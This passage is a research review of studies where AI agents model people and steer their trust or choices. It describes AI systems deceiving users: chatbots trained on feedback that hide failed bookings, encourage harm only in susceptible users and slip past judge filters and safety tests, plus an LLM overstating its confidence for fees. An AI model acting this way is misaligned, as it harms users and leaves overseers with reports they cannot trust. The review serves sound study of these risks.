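If people do the opposite of what the robot advises, the bonus lowers the team's score by 65 points. If they use their own judgment, it raises the score by 46, because the bonus partly protects them from a robot with the wrong human model. When trust starts at 2/3, the bonus lowers the score by only about 3 points. The bonus doesn't entirely remove the incentive to give false advice. At the last site, where the bonus is worth almost nothing, the robot still gives false advice to people who distrust it.

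The false advice isn't exploitation, because the robot has no goals apart from the team's. People who do the opposite of the advice they get score 110 points more with the robot that misleads them than with the one that expects them to ignore its advice. People who use their own judgment lose 98 points, but the robot loses the same 98. These results depend on an assumption about people that the study did not test. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, but their simulations included no real people.

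### Keeping drivers guessing

The people in these simulations never try to take advantage of the robot, but real people may. A driver who learns that a self-driving car always yields can refuse to let it merge. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a controller that estimates how strongly a driver expects the car to yield, then chooses movements to change that expectation.

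Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and each encountered three versions of a merging car 20 times per version. The first was predictable and accommodating, and people increasingly refused to let it in. The second made it hard to tell whether it would yield, so people became cautious and let it in. The third switched between these styles, becoming unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

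| Car's behavior | Median trust (1–7) | Median comfort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |
| Switches between them | 3 | 4 |

The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one and lost less of their trust. Drivers had less road space and comfort than with the accommodating version, and they reported the difference. The researchers built this tactic in by rewarding unpredictability in the controller's objective. The trust term in that objective measures only how predictable the car is, so the drivers' ratings are the only evidence of what they felt.

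### Which mistakes cost the most reliance

People can also come to rely less on a decision aid because of its mistakes. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider might cause this on purpose. They asked people to identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI model that was right 96% of the time. Each of the 225 participants with valid data gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then chose a final answer. The researchers made the AI fail on five of the first 16 photographs, which were picked at random for some participants and, for others, were ones on which people tend to feel sure of the answer.

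The AI made no mistakes on the last ten photographs, but people who had seen it fail on photographs they felt sure about agreed with it less often than people who had seen it fail at random. They were underrelying on it, since every answer they rejected was correct.

The effect was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. The difference in self-reported trust fell just short of significance. There was also no clear difference in how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. That weakens the result, because switching is a more direct sign of reliance than agreement, which can happen when the person and the AI are both right independently.

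Lu and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to people's choices. The model estimates a person's trust from the advice they have accepted or rejected, and predicts how a further mistake would change it. A planner that used these estimates reduced reliance more efficiently than simple rules did, but only in simulations. In one of the two tests, the simulated people came from the same kind of model that the planner used, which probably made them easier to predict than real people.

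If people judge an AI mainly by the cases where they already know the answer, an agent could keep them relying on it by making its mistakes in other cases. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it compared mistakes on familiar photographs with random mistakes, not with mistakes on difficult photographs. Dana's assistant could keep her relying on it this way, because an overpriced room doesn't contradict anything she is sure of.

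### Explanations designed to change a decision

An agent can also influence people without changing its advice. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave people one of four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. An AI model recommended an answer and explained it with scores for how much each fact or word had counted for or against that answer.

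The researchers recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers then started with random scores for the explanation and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They kept the recommendation the same and required the scores to support it on balance. But they did not use the AI model's inner workings, so the explanation no longer described how the model had reached its recommendation.

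For the harmful use, Li and Yin chose scores that would push people toward biased decisions, such as "high income" for men and "low income" for women, or "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "won't" for white ones. They measured unfairness as the difference in error rates between groups. The altered explanations significantly increased the difference in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the difference in false negatives in the bias task, compared with ordinary explanations. The effect in the toxicity task was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

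For the helpful use, the researchers combined people's independent judgments with the AI's recommendations, which gave more accurate answers than either alone. They then chose scores that would push people toward those answers. People became more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was again toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary explanations. The researchers recruited people for this test later than the comparison group, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the improvement.

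Both uses are manipulation because people mistook the scores for the AI's reasons. The helpful use is a clear case of manipulation without exploitation.

Participants did not seem to notice that the explanations had been altered. They rated them about as useful, transparent and easy to understand as the ordinary ones, and reported about as much trust in the AI. This evidence is indirect because each person saw only one kind of explanation and the survey did not ask whether anything looked wrong. Still, drivers in Mun and colleagues' study gave clearly lower ratings to a car that was hard to predict. Ratings may reveal steering that makes an agent unpleasant to deal with, but miss steering that looks like help.

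### When confidence brings in work

In these systems, the researchers chose the result that the agent should produce. The agent in *The Confidence Game* has its own interest, because it earns a fee for each task the user delegates. The user can do a task herself, which always works and leaves her with 0.50 after the effort. Or she can pay the agent 0.10 to try, and she gets 1 if it succeeds. Delegating is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent has an 85% chance of success on tasks that are easy for it and a 15% chance on hard ones. Only the agent knows which kind a task is, and it reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever will earn the most fees over two rounds.

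The main theorem is that a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium when its reports affect its fees. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would take a report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy, and would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent would then claim high confidence on hard tasks too, because it could collect the fee and keep its reputation when it failed. The user would therefore be wrong to expect honesty.

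The agent bluffs on every hard task if its reputation is good enough to survive a failure. If one failure would cost it the next fee, bluffing earns it a fee now but carries an 85% chance of losing the next one. It then bluffs every time if it values the first fee at more than 0.85 times the second, and only some of the time if it is more patient. A patient agent bluffs more often when the user trusts it more at the start, because she forgives failures more easily.

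The researchers put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's position. They gave it each task's true chance of success and told it that it was strategic and should maximize its payoff. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. In 36 of those combinations, no report could affect its payoff, so bluffing in them isn't evidence that the model was responding to the fee.

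Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed 72% of the time, mainly because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a high report. It put the chance at 68% on average in cases where she was certain to delegate. A more accurate estimate would have given it more reason to bluff.

Bluffing at this rate can make an agent useless. Suppose half of the tasks are hard and the agent reports high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. It then succeeds on just under 60% of the tasks for which it reports high confidence. A user who knows this does best to ignore the reports and do every task herself, which gives her an average of 0.50 per task. A user who believes the reports averages slightly less. With an honest agent, either user would average 0.625.

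Across all the cases studied, a user who takes the agent's reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. She could recover less than a third of this loss by learning how the agent reports. She can't recover the rest because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

The model also answered real mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points without the game and by 19.2 points in it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time without the game and 74% in it.

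No people took part in these experiments. The first used a simulated user that followed a rule for updating beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem, and the mathematics experiment had no user. A real user might be more gullible than the simulated one, or might stop delegating after one bad experience. The amount of overstatement also varied with the wording of the instructions, so the 56% figure is not a fixed property of the model.

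### Who chose the objective?

The studies differ in whether anyone asked for the misleading behavior and in whose interests it served.

| Study | What the agent pursues | Misleading or unsettling behavior | Origin of the behavior | Who encountered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Team's score | Deliberate failures | Emerged from planning | Simulated people |
| Guo and colleagues | Team's score | False advice | Emerged from planning | Simulated people |
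| Mun and colleagues | Successful merges | Unpredictable driving | Part of the objective | 30 drivers |
| Lu and colleagues | Less reliance on the AI | Mistakes at chosen moments | Requested | 225 people, but only simulated people for the planner |
| Li and Yin | Decisions chosen by the researchers | Altered explanations | Requested | Real participants |
| *The Confidence Game* | The agent's fees | Overstated confidence | Encouraged by the instructions | A perfectly rational rule |

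In two simulation studies, a robot deceived a person without being asked to, but the two shared a score, so the robot had nothing to gain at the person's expense. These simulations show that a planner can produce deception with only a goal and a model of the human. It could do the same if its goal were to earn commissions, but neither study gave the robot such a goal. In the experiments where real people were misled into worse decisions, the researchers had chosen the harm in advance. Those experiments show that a human model can be accurate enough to cause harm, but they don't show that an agent would choose to cause it.

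*The Confidence Game* comes closest to combining the two, with an agent that has an interest of its own and was not told to overstate its confidence. But its instructions described it as strategic and said that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, which is a strong hint. The agent, a language model, was also following a description of the incentives and had not learned from rewards. None of the agents in these studies had to discover through its own training that a person's trust was worth exploiting.

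## Do language models trained on simulated users learn whom to manipulate?

A chatbot can learn to mislead people without instructions or hints if misleading replies earn more approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users. They wanted to find out whether it would learn to mislead them, and whether it would single out the users on whom this works. This early experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and that is far weaker than the chatbots people use today.

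### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers usually pay people to rate a chatbot's replies. Ratings from users are free and measure customer satisfaction, which companies want to increase. But users normally give a thumbs up or thumbs down to a single reply, while the usual training method needs comparisons of two replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from replies individually labeled good or bad.

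Each round of training began with a batch of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 openings for them, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice. A simulated user, in most settings another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the simulated user was to give each one. For example, a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 3 gave a reward of 6.5.

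The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the best ones and less likely to give replies like the worst. The updated chatbot then held the next batch of conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising.

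The chatbot's replies vary at random, and if a slightly more indulgent one gets a higher rating, the next version is slightly more indulgent on average. This process can produce harmful replies even though no step is designed to find them. In these experiments, a few rounds were enough to overcome the chatbot's safety training.

### What the chatbot learned

There were four settings, and in each one the simulated users tended to reward the wrong thing.

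| Setting | What earns a high rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish | Gives appropriate advice | Encourages violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking | Not mentioning that a booking failed | Reports the error | Claims success, talks the user out of booking or carries on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Encouraging a risk that the user then enjoys | Mostly gives sound advice | Leaves out the dangers, and users take the risk much more often |
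| Politics | Agreeing with the user's views | Often agrees already | Agrees with even the most extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Users in this setting already wanted to do something harmful, and they rewarded the chatbot for agreeing. Researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

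The users who asked for advice had not made up their minds. One transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the chatbot answered that missing one wouldn't make much difference. It had learned to manipulate users by leaving out the dangers, because simulated users who took a risk always enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

In the booking setting, the reservation system failed every time, and only the chatbot could see the error message. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the problem. After training, it told one couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary at a restaurant whose system was down. This deception didn't depend on finding a careless or gullible user, because no user could see what the chatbot had done.

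Harmful behavior also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. That is least realistic for therapy, where many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement to do something they know is harmful. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy training with a mixture of users. Only susceptible users approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful things they were leaning toward. In the most uneven mixture, only 2% were susceptible.

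The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store, listing the person's age, job, history and character traits. The traits implied that susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made decisions independently.

The chatbot learned to encourage harm among the 2% while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of the others. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had yelled at his sous chef, snapped at his wife and wanted help with his anger. The versions differed only in their character traits. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for admitting the harm he was causing and offered to explore the reasons for his anger. It told the other Mateo, who believed its advice was infallible, that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more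 often.

Some invented ratings show why training favors this behavior:

| Chatbot's policy | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies to everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful replies only to susceptible users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would give good replies, so the third policy exploits susceptible users in the same way the travel assistant exploits Dana. A company that tracked the average rating would hardly notice the exploitation, because the average rises by only 0.12.

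A chatbot can learn from a gain this small because training uses only the best and worst conversations. If susceptible users give good replies some of the lowest ratings in the batch, they can supply almost a third of the thumbs-down examples despite making up 2% of the users.

The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users susceptible. In one test from the version Williams and colleagues published in 2025, the notes hinted only at a favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible users, possibly because a note that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful with them.

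In the hardest test, there were no notes and both groups opened with the same messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It often mistook one group for the other, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who did not reward it for doing so.

As Williams and colleagues point out, the "gullible" users consistently approved of encouragement and of nothing else, so they weren't easily fooled when they gave ratings, either. The chatbot learned to recognize people whose approval it could win with harmful replies, which is different from learning who will believe a lie.

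### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix examples of safe and unsafe replies from two public datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case.

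In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. When the system failed for someone who wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot didn't mention the error and suggested that reading so many subtitles could be tiring. The user had raised this worry earlier, so the reply sounded considerate. The judge could see the error messages and had been instructed to count hiding an error as deception, but it still let many such conversations through.

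Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings, where the judge removed most of the harmful conversations but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. This may be because the more indulgent of two acceptable replies still tended to get the higher rating, so training kept making the chatbot more indulgent.

A developer might hope to catch the problem by testing the finished chatbot. The researchers used two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first measures how much a chatbot's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user comments on the work, for example by saying they like it. The third measures how often the chatbot produces at least one toxic completion when it tries to complete a sentence 25 times. Higher scores are worse.

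| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on standard tests, which ask every chatbot the same questions and contain none of the cues that set off the harmful behavior. The chatbot with added safety data is more worrying because it scored much better than the original but still encouraged harm in therapy conversations. It seems to have learned from the safety examples to do well on questions that resemble safety tests.

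A judge can detect the obvious cases by reading the chatbot's replies to the kinds of users it was trained on. But only the developer has those conversations, and the judge in this experiment often missed the subtler behavior in the booking and advice settings.

The chatbot's own explanations were also unreliable. Williams and colleagues asked it to write down its reasons before replying, which it had not done in training. It sometimes described a manipulative aim, such as keeping a user coming back, but more often argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. It gave detailed answers only when the researchers pressed it hard for its motives, and a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its reply.

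### Are the simulated users too unrealistic?

No real booking system fails every time, and skipping medication doesn't always turn out well. The researchers also wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harmful replies. A skeptic could say that the chatbot learned to exploit a flaw the researchers had built into the reward.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does, and that a small minority of users is enough for it to emerge. They also argue that some real people would reward bad replies, because people like to hear that they are right, often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose.

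This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users, but a weaker answer to the objection that no real group is consistent enough for a chatbot to learn to recognize it. The simulated minority approved of encouragement every time, and in the main experiment the notes described them in similar terms. A real person struggling with an addiction might welcome encouragement one evening and resent it the next morning, and most people never click either button. But 2% of a million users is 20,000 people, so a large company could collect many examples even if each were a weak signal.

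The booking result doesn't depend on an unusual minority of users. Any user who believes that a booking has succeeded has a reason to be pleased, and may not discover the failure until they arrive at the restaurant. If the company asks for ratings at the end of the conversation, a model that lies about the booking gets a good rating.

The chatbot may also have learned to please Llama-3-8B-Instruct in ways that wouldn't please people, a form of simulator hacking. To test this directly, the researchers would have had to train harmful chatbots on real people's feedback over several rounds, which would be expensive and might be unethical. They instead cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made language models better at misleading the people who evaluated them.

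The experiment suggests that if some users reward harmful replies and leave recognizable cues, training a model on user approval can teach it to find them, even if nobody intends this. The experiment can't establish how many such users there are.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to compete for an audience instead of pleasing one user at a time. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of both messages, so it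 was learning to model its audience directly.

After this second kind of training, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions. The instructions told them to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked their messages for several kinds of harm and found these rates:

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
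| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell. In one sales pitch, the model invented a silicone case for a watch when the product description didn't mention silicone.

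The study's best-known figures make the effect look larger. El and Zou report that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The second figure reflects a rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The first means that Qwen's win rate was 7.5 percentage points above 50%, not that engagement grew by 7.5%. They also pair a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain in votes was Llama's and the increase in disinformation was Qwen's.

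El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches with people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Deception can explain very little of this preference, because training added only about three misleading pitches per thousand. The model mostly became more appealing in other ways, and some deception came with that. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely won more often.

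Training models to predict the audience's thoughts had no consistent effect on harm. It led to more harm than the simpler training in six of the ten cases, less in three and the same amount in one. It also couldn't teach the models whom to deceive, because all 20 people saw the same message. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore evidence that competing for approval can make models less truthful, but not that they learn to find susceptible people.

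### Sycophancy in current models

Both training studies used small models. Stronger models might be better at telling users apart, but they have usually had more safety training too, so it is hard to predict from these results whether they would learn to target people.

Current models still give in to users. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement, praise or a one-sided draft. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies. A model failed if a second language model judged that it had made any unjustified concession to the user. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the time.

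The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one in which another model had already failed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. About two thirds of the failures were mild, meaning the model could have fixed them by changing a single clause. But 94% of the failures that the judge identified came after the first reply, so tests that stop after one reply could miss most of them.

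Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. It also made the models colder. In a separate set of scenarios, Gemini's rate of ignoring or distorting what users said about their feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer instruction that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem but left more sycophancy than the first (24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra). The researchers had tuned the longer instruction on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

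Pulipaka and colleagues did not train the models or examine where their sycophancy came from. They cite two other 2026 studies in which carefully filtered training data still produced sycophancy, which fits the failure of the judge in the therapy and politics settings. But their test can't reveal targeting, because it doesn't compare how a model treats different people who make the same request, like the two versions of Mateo.

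None of these studies shows a model learning to single out vulnerable users in ordinary commercial training. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They name Chai Research, whose staff described training chatbots to keep users engaged. This suggests that training on user feedback may have contributed, but weaker safety training or the kinds of people who use companion apps could also explain the pattern.

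A clearer commercial case involves sycophancy in general. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. People noticed quickly because the model flattered so many of them, and the problem would have been much harder to spot if it had flattered only 2% of its users.

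## Does steering learned on simulated people work on real people?

Simple games played for pennies are a safe way to test whether steering learned on simulated people works on real ones. The most direct test is in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), where programs learned to steer simulated players and then played with real ones.

### Learning to steer from recordings

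The researchers first trained a neural network to predict a person's next move, using recordings of people playing a game under ordinary conditions. The network keeps a summary of the moves and rewards so far and updates it after every round. The researchers then froze this network and used it as a simulated human to train a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary used the simulated human's summary to select what would happen next in the game. It earned a reward when the simulated human behaved as the researchers wanted.

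When the adversary played against a real person, the simulated human no longer made choices. It only tracked the person's moves and updated its summary, which the adversary used to plan.

In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give the target more rewards.

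It relied on timing instead. It put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. If it could predict every choice, someone who chose the target 70 times and the other square 30 times would get 25 rewards from the target and none from the other square.

In one simulated game, the adversary began by rewarding the target square several times in a row, then rewarded it only occasionally to save some rewards for later. When the player chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success. With that player, the adversary put a reward on the other square right after each failed attempt, when the player was about to leave it.

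Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to steer a simulated human, built from the choices of 484 people, toward a target option. The simulated human chose the target 76.4% of the time. When the adversary was tested on a separate group of 157 people, they chose it 70% of the time. Players with no preference would choose it 50% of the time, so about three quarters of the effect carried over to real people.

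This kind of steering doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. If the rewards came at random times, each choice would have a 25% chance of being rewarded, so a player would win about 25 times in 100 whatever they chose. A player steered by a perfect predictor would also win 25 times. The experiment shows that a program can learn to shape people's choices, but not that the people were worse off.

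The researchers also trained an adversary against an imitation of Q-learning programs, then ran each of the two adversaries against the imitation the other was trained on. The table shows how often each imitation chose the target.

| Adversary trained on | Imitation of people | Imitation of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Imitation of Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

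Each adversary lost most of its advantage when it faced a kind of player it had not trained on. A developer who simulates people with a textbook learning rule may therefore get an agent that can hardly steer real people, while one who builds the simulation from recordings of human play gets an agent that can.

Another game tested attention. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary chose when the rare shape appeared, without any information about the person's responses. It put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people tend to make mistakes, but spaced them out enough to keep people from becoming alert. The 139 people who played with its schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the rare shape at random times. The researchers recruited the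 two groups separately, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But if attention fades in predictable ways, an agent could time a mistake so that it is more likely to be missed, without knowing anything about the person meant to catch it.

### A trustee that learned to build trust

The third game was a ten-round trust game. Real people played the investor and received 20 units, worth a cent each, in every round. The program played the trustee. It received triple the amount the investor sent and could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that money.

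To build a simulated investor, Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people play with a trustee that returned random amounts. People generally sent more after a larger repayment. The researchers then trained two trustees against the simulated investor, rewarding one for its own earnings and penalizing the other for any gap between its total earnings and the investor's.

The profit-seeking trustee played with 209 people. It made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent only about a fifth of their money in an early round, it returned up to 75% of the tripled sum to get them to send more. It earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair one. Its plan resembles the farsighted trustee's in the constructed ten-round example. It learned this plan by practicing on a simulated investor whose network had only three memory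 units, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*.

The fairness-seeking trustee played with 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. When an investor sent 10 units, it returned about 30% of the 30 it received, which left each of them with about 20. But it couldn't close the gap in a round when the investor sent very little, because someone who sends 3 units keeps 17 and the trustee gets only 9. So this trustee also made high repayments early to build trust, and people sent more as the game continued.

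The two trustees had practiced on the same simulated investor, and both learned to build trust. They used that trust differently because their rewards differed.

Whether the first trustee exploited people is less clear. The random trustee returned half of the tripled money on average, so people could earn more by trusting it than by keeping their money. But it wasn't designed to earn money, so a more useful comparison would be a selfish trustee that has no model of the investor and returns nothing. The experiment didn't include one. People may have done better with the first trustee than they would have with a selfish one, because it at least paid them well for a few rounds. The experiment therefore shows that a program can profit from predicting people's reliance, but not whether the predictions left people worse off.

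### When people react in new ways

Both trustees did slightly worse with people than in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues think this may be partly because the people they tested differed from those whose play they had recorded. They also warn that, as with simulated chatbot users, training can push the game into situations where the simulated human is unreliable. The recorded investors had played only with a trustee that repaid at random.

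To limit the problem, the researchers kept their networks small, which makes wild guesses less likely. Like Suh and colleagues, they suggest retraining the simulated human repeatedly, in this study on the new games, and they expect this to work in many cases. A company that records how customers react to its assistant would collect such data anyway, so errors in the first simulated customers may protect real customers only temporarily.

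Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, followed a similar procedure to help people cooperate. Four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner divided some or all of the pool among the players, and each player decided how much to put back and how much to keep as earnings. The amount put back grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200. If everyone kept too much, the pool emptied and the game ended.

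The researchers recorded people playing under many different rules for dividing the pool and trained networks to imitate them. They then rewarded a planner for the simulated players' total earnings. The planner learned to cut off players who put nothing back, usually for one to five rounds, and then draw them back in with a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full.

With real people, the planner produced about 150% more earnings than the best of three simple rules. That rule gave each player a share in proportion to what they had just returned, so it permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing. No game under it ended with all four players still taking part, compared with about 36% of games under the planner.

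The simulated players predicted these outcomes closely. They also predicted how people would respond to a rule that none of the recorded players had encountered. Koster and colleagues designed this rule to imitate the planner in a form they could explain:

share of the pool divided equally = (units in the pool / 200)^22

The rule divides a full pool equally among the players, but it divides only about a third of the pool equally at 190 units and only a tenth at 180. The rest goes to players in proportion to what they last put back. People earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, as the simulation had predicted.

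This is stronger evidence than the adversary results that simulations can carry over to real people, probably because the recordings covered so many rules. The choice was also unusually simple, since people only moved a slider. A simulated customer who has to write messages and judge itineraries can differ from a real one in many more ways.

The researchers later trained another planner on more recordings. It earned people more than the simple rule did, but less equally, and people clearly preferred the rule. They found the rule fairer and easier to understand, though this may be partly because the researchers had explained it to them. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, and earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new planner but fell under the proportional rule. Experience made the steering more effective because cooperating with the planner also benefited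 the players, whereas people who understand that a trustee plans to cheat them can stop sending it money.

### Steering without a simulated human

An agent can also learn to steer people from recordings alone. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023), agents learned from recorded games of Overcooked between pairs of people. Because the agents couldn't try actions out during training, the training method lowered the scores they gave to actions that the recordings didn't support.

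In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner and go to fetch ingredients. In one test game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The recordings contain no example of this strategy. The training method produced it by combining the behavior of people who had put down a plate they picked up by mistake with that of others who had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby.

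In another experiment, tomato-only soups earned double, and the agent also learned to estimate its partner's current strategy. It blocked the way to the onions while the partner seemed to be heading for them, then went back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

Ten people tested the agents, which scored higher than agents trained to imitate human play. To check that the improvement came from influencing people, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents in the second experiment with a program that always fetched onions and so could not be influenced. All the agents did about equally well with this program.

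The people in these games shared the agent's score, so the steering helped them too. Hong and colleagues warn that the same skill can do harm if the agent has the wrong objective, and give recommendation systems that waste people's time as an example. A test on ten volunteers in a cooking game doesn't show how well the method would work on shoppers. But a company might be able to use records of ordinary behavior to train an agent that steers real customers, without needing a realistic simulated customer, even if nobody in those records was trying to influence anyone.

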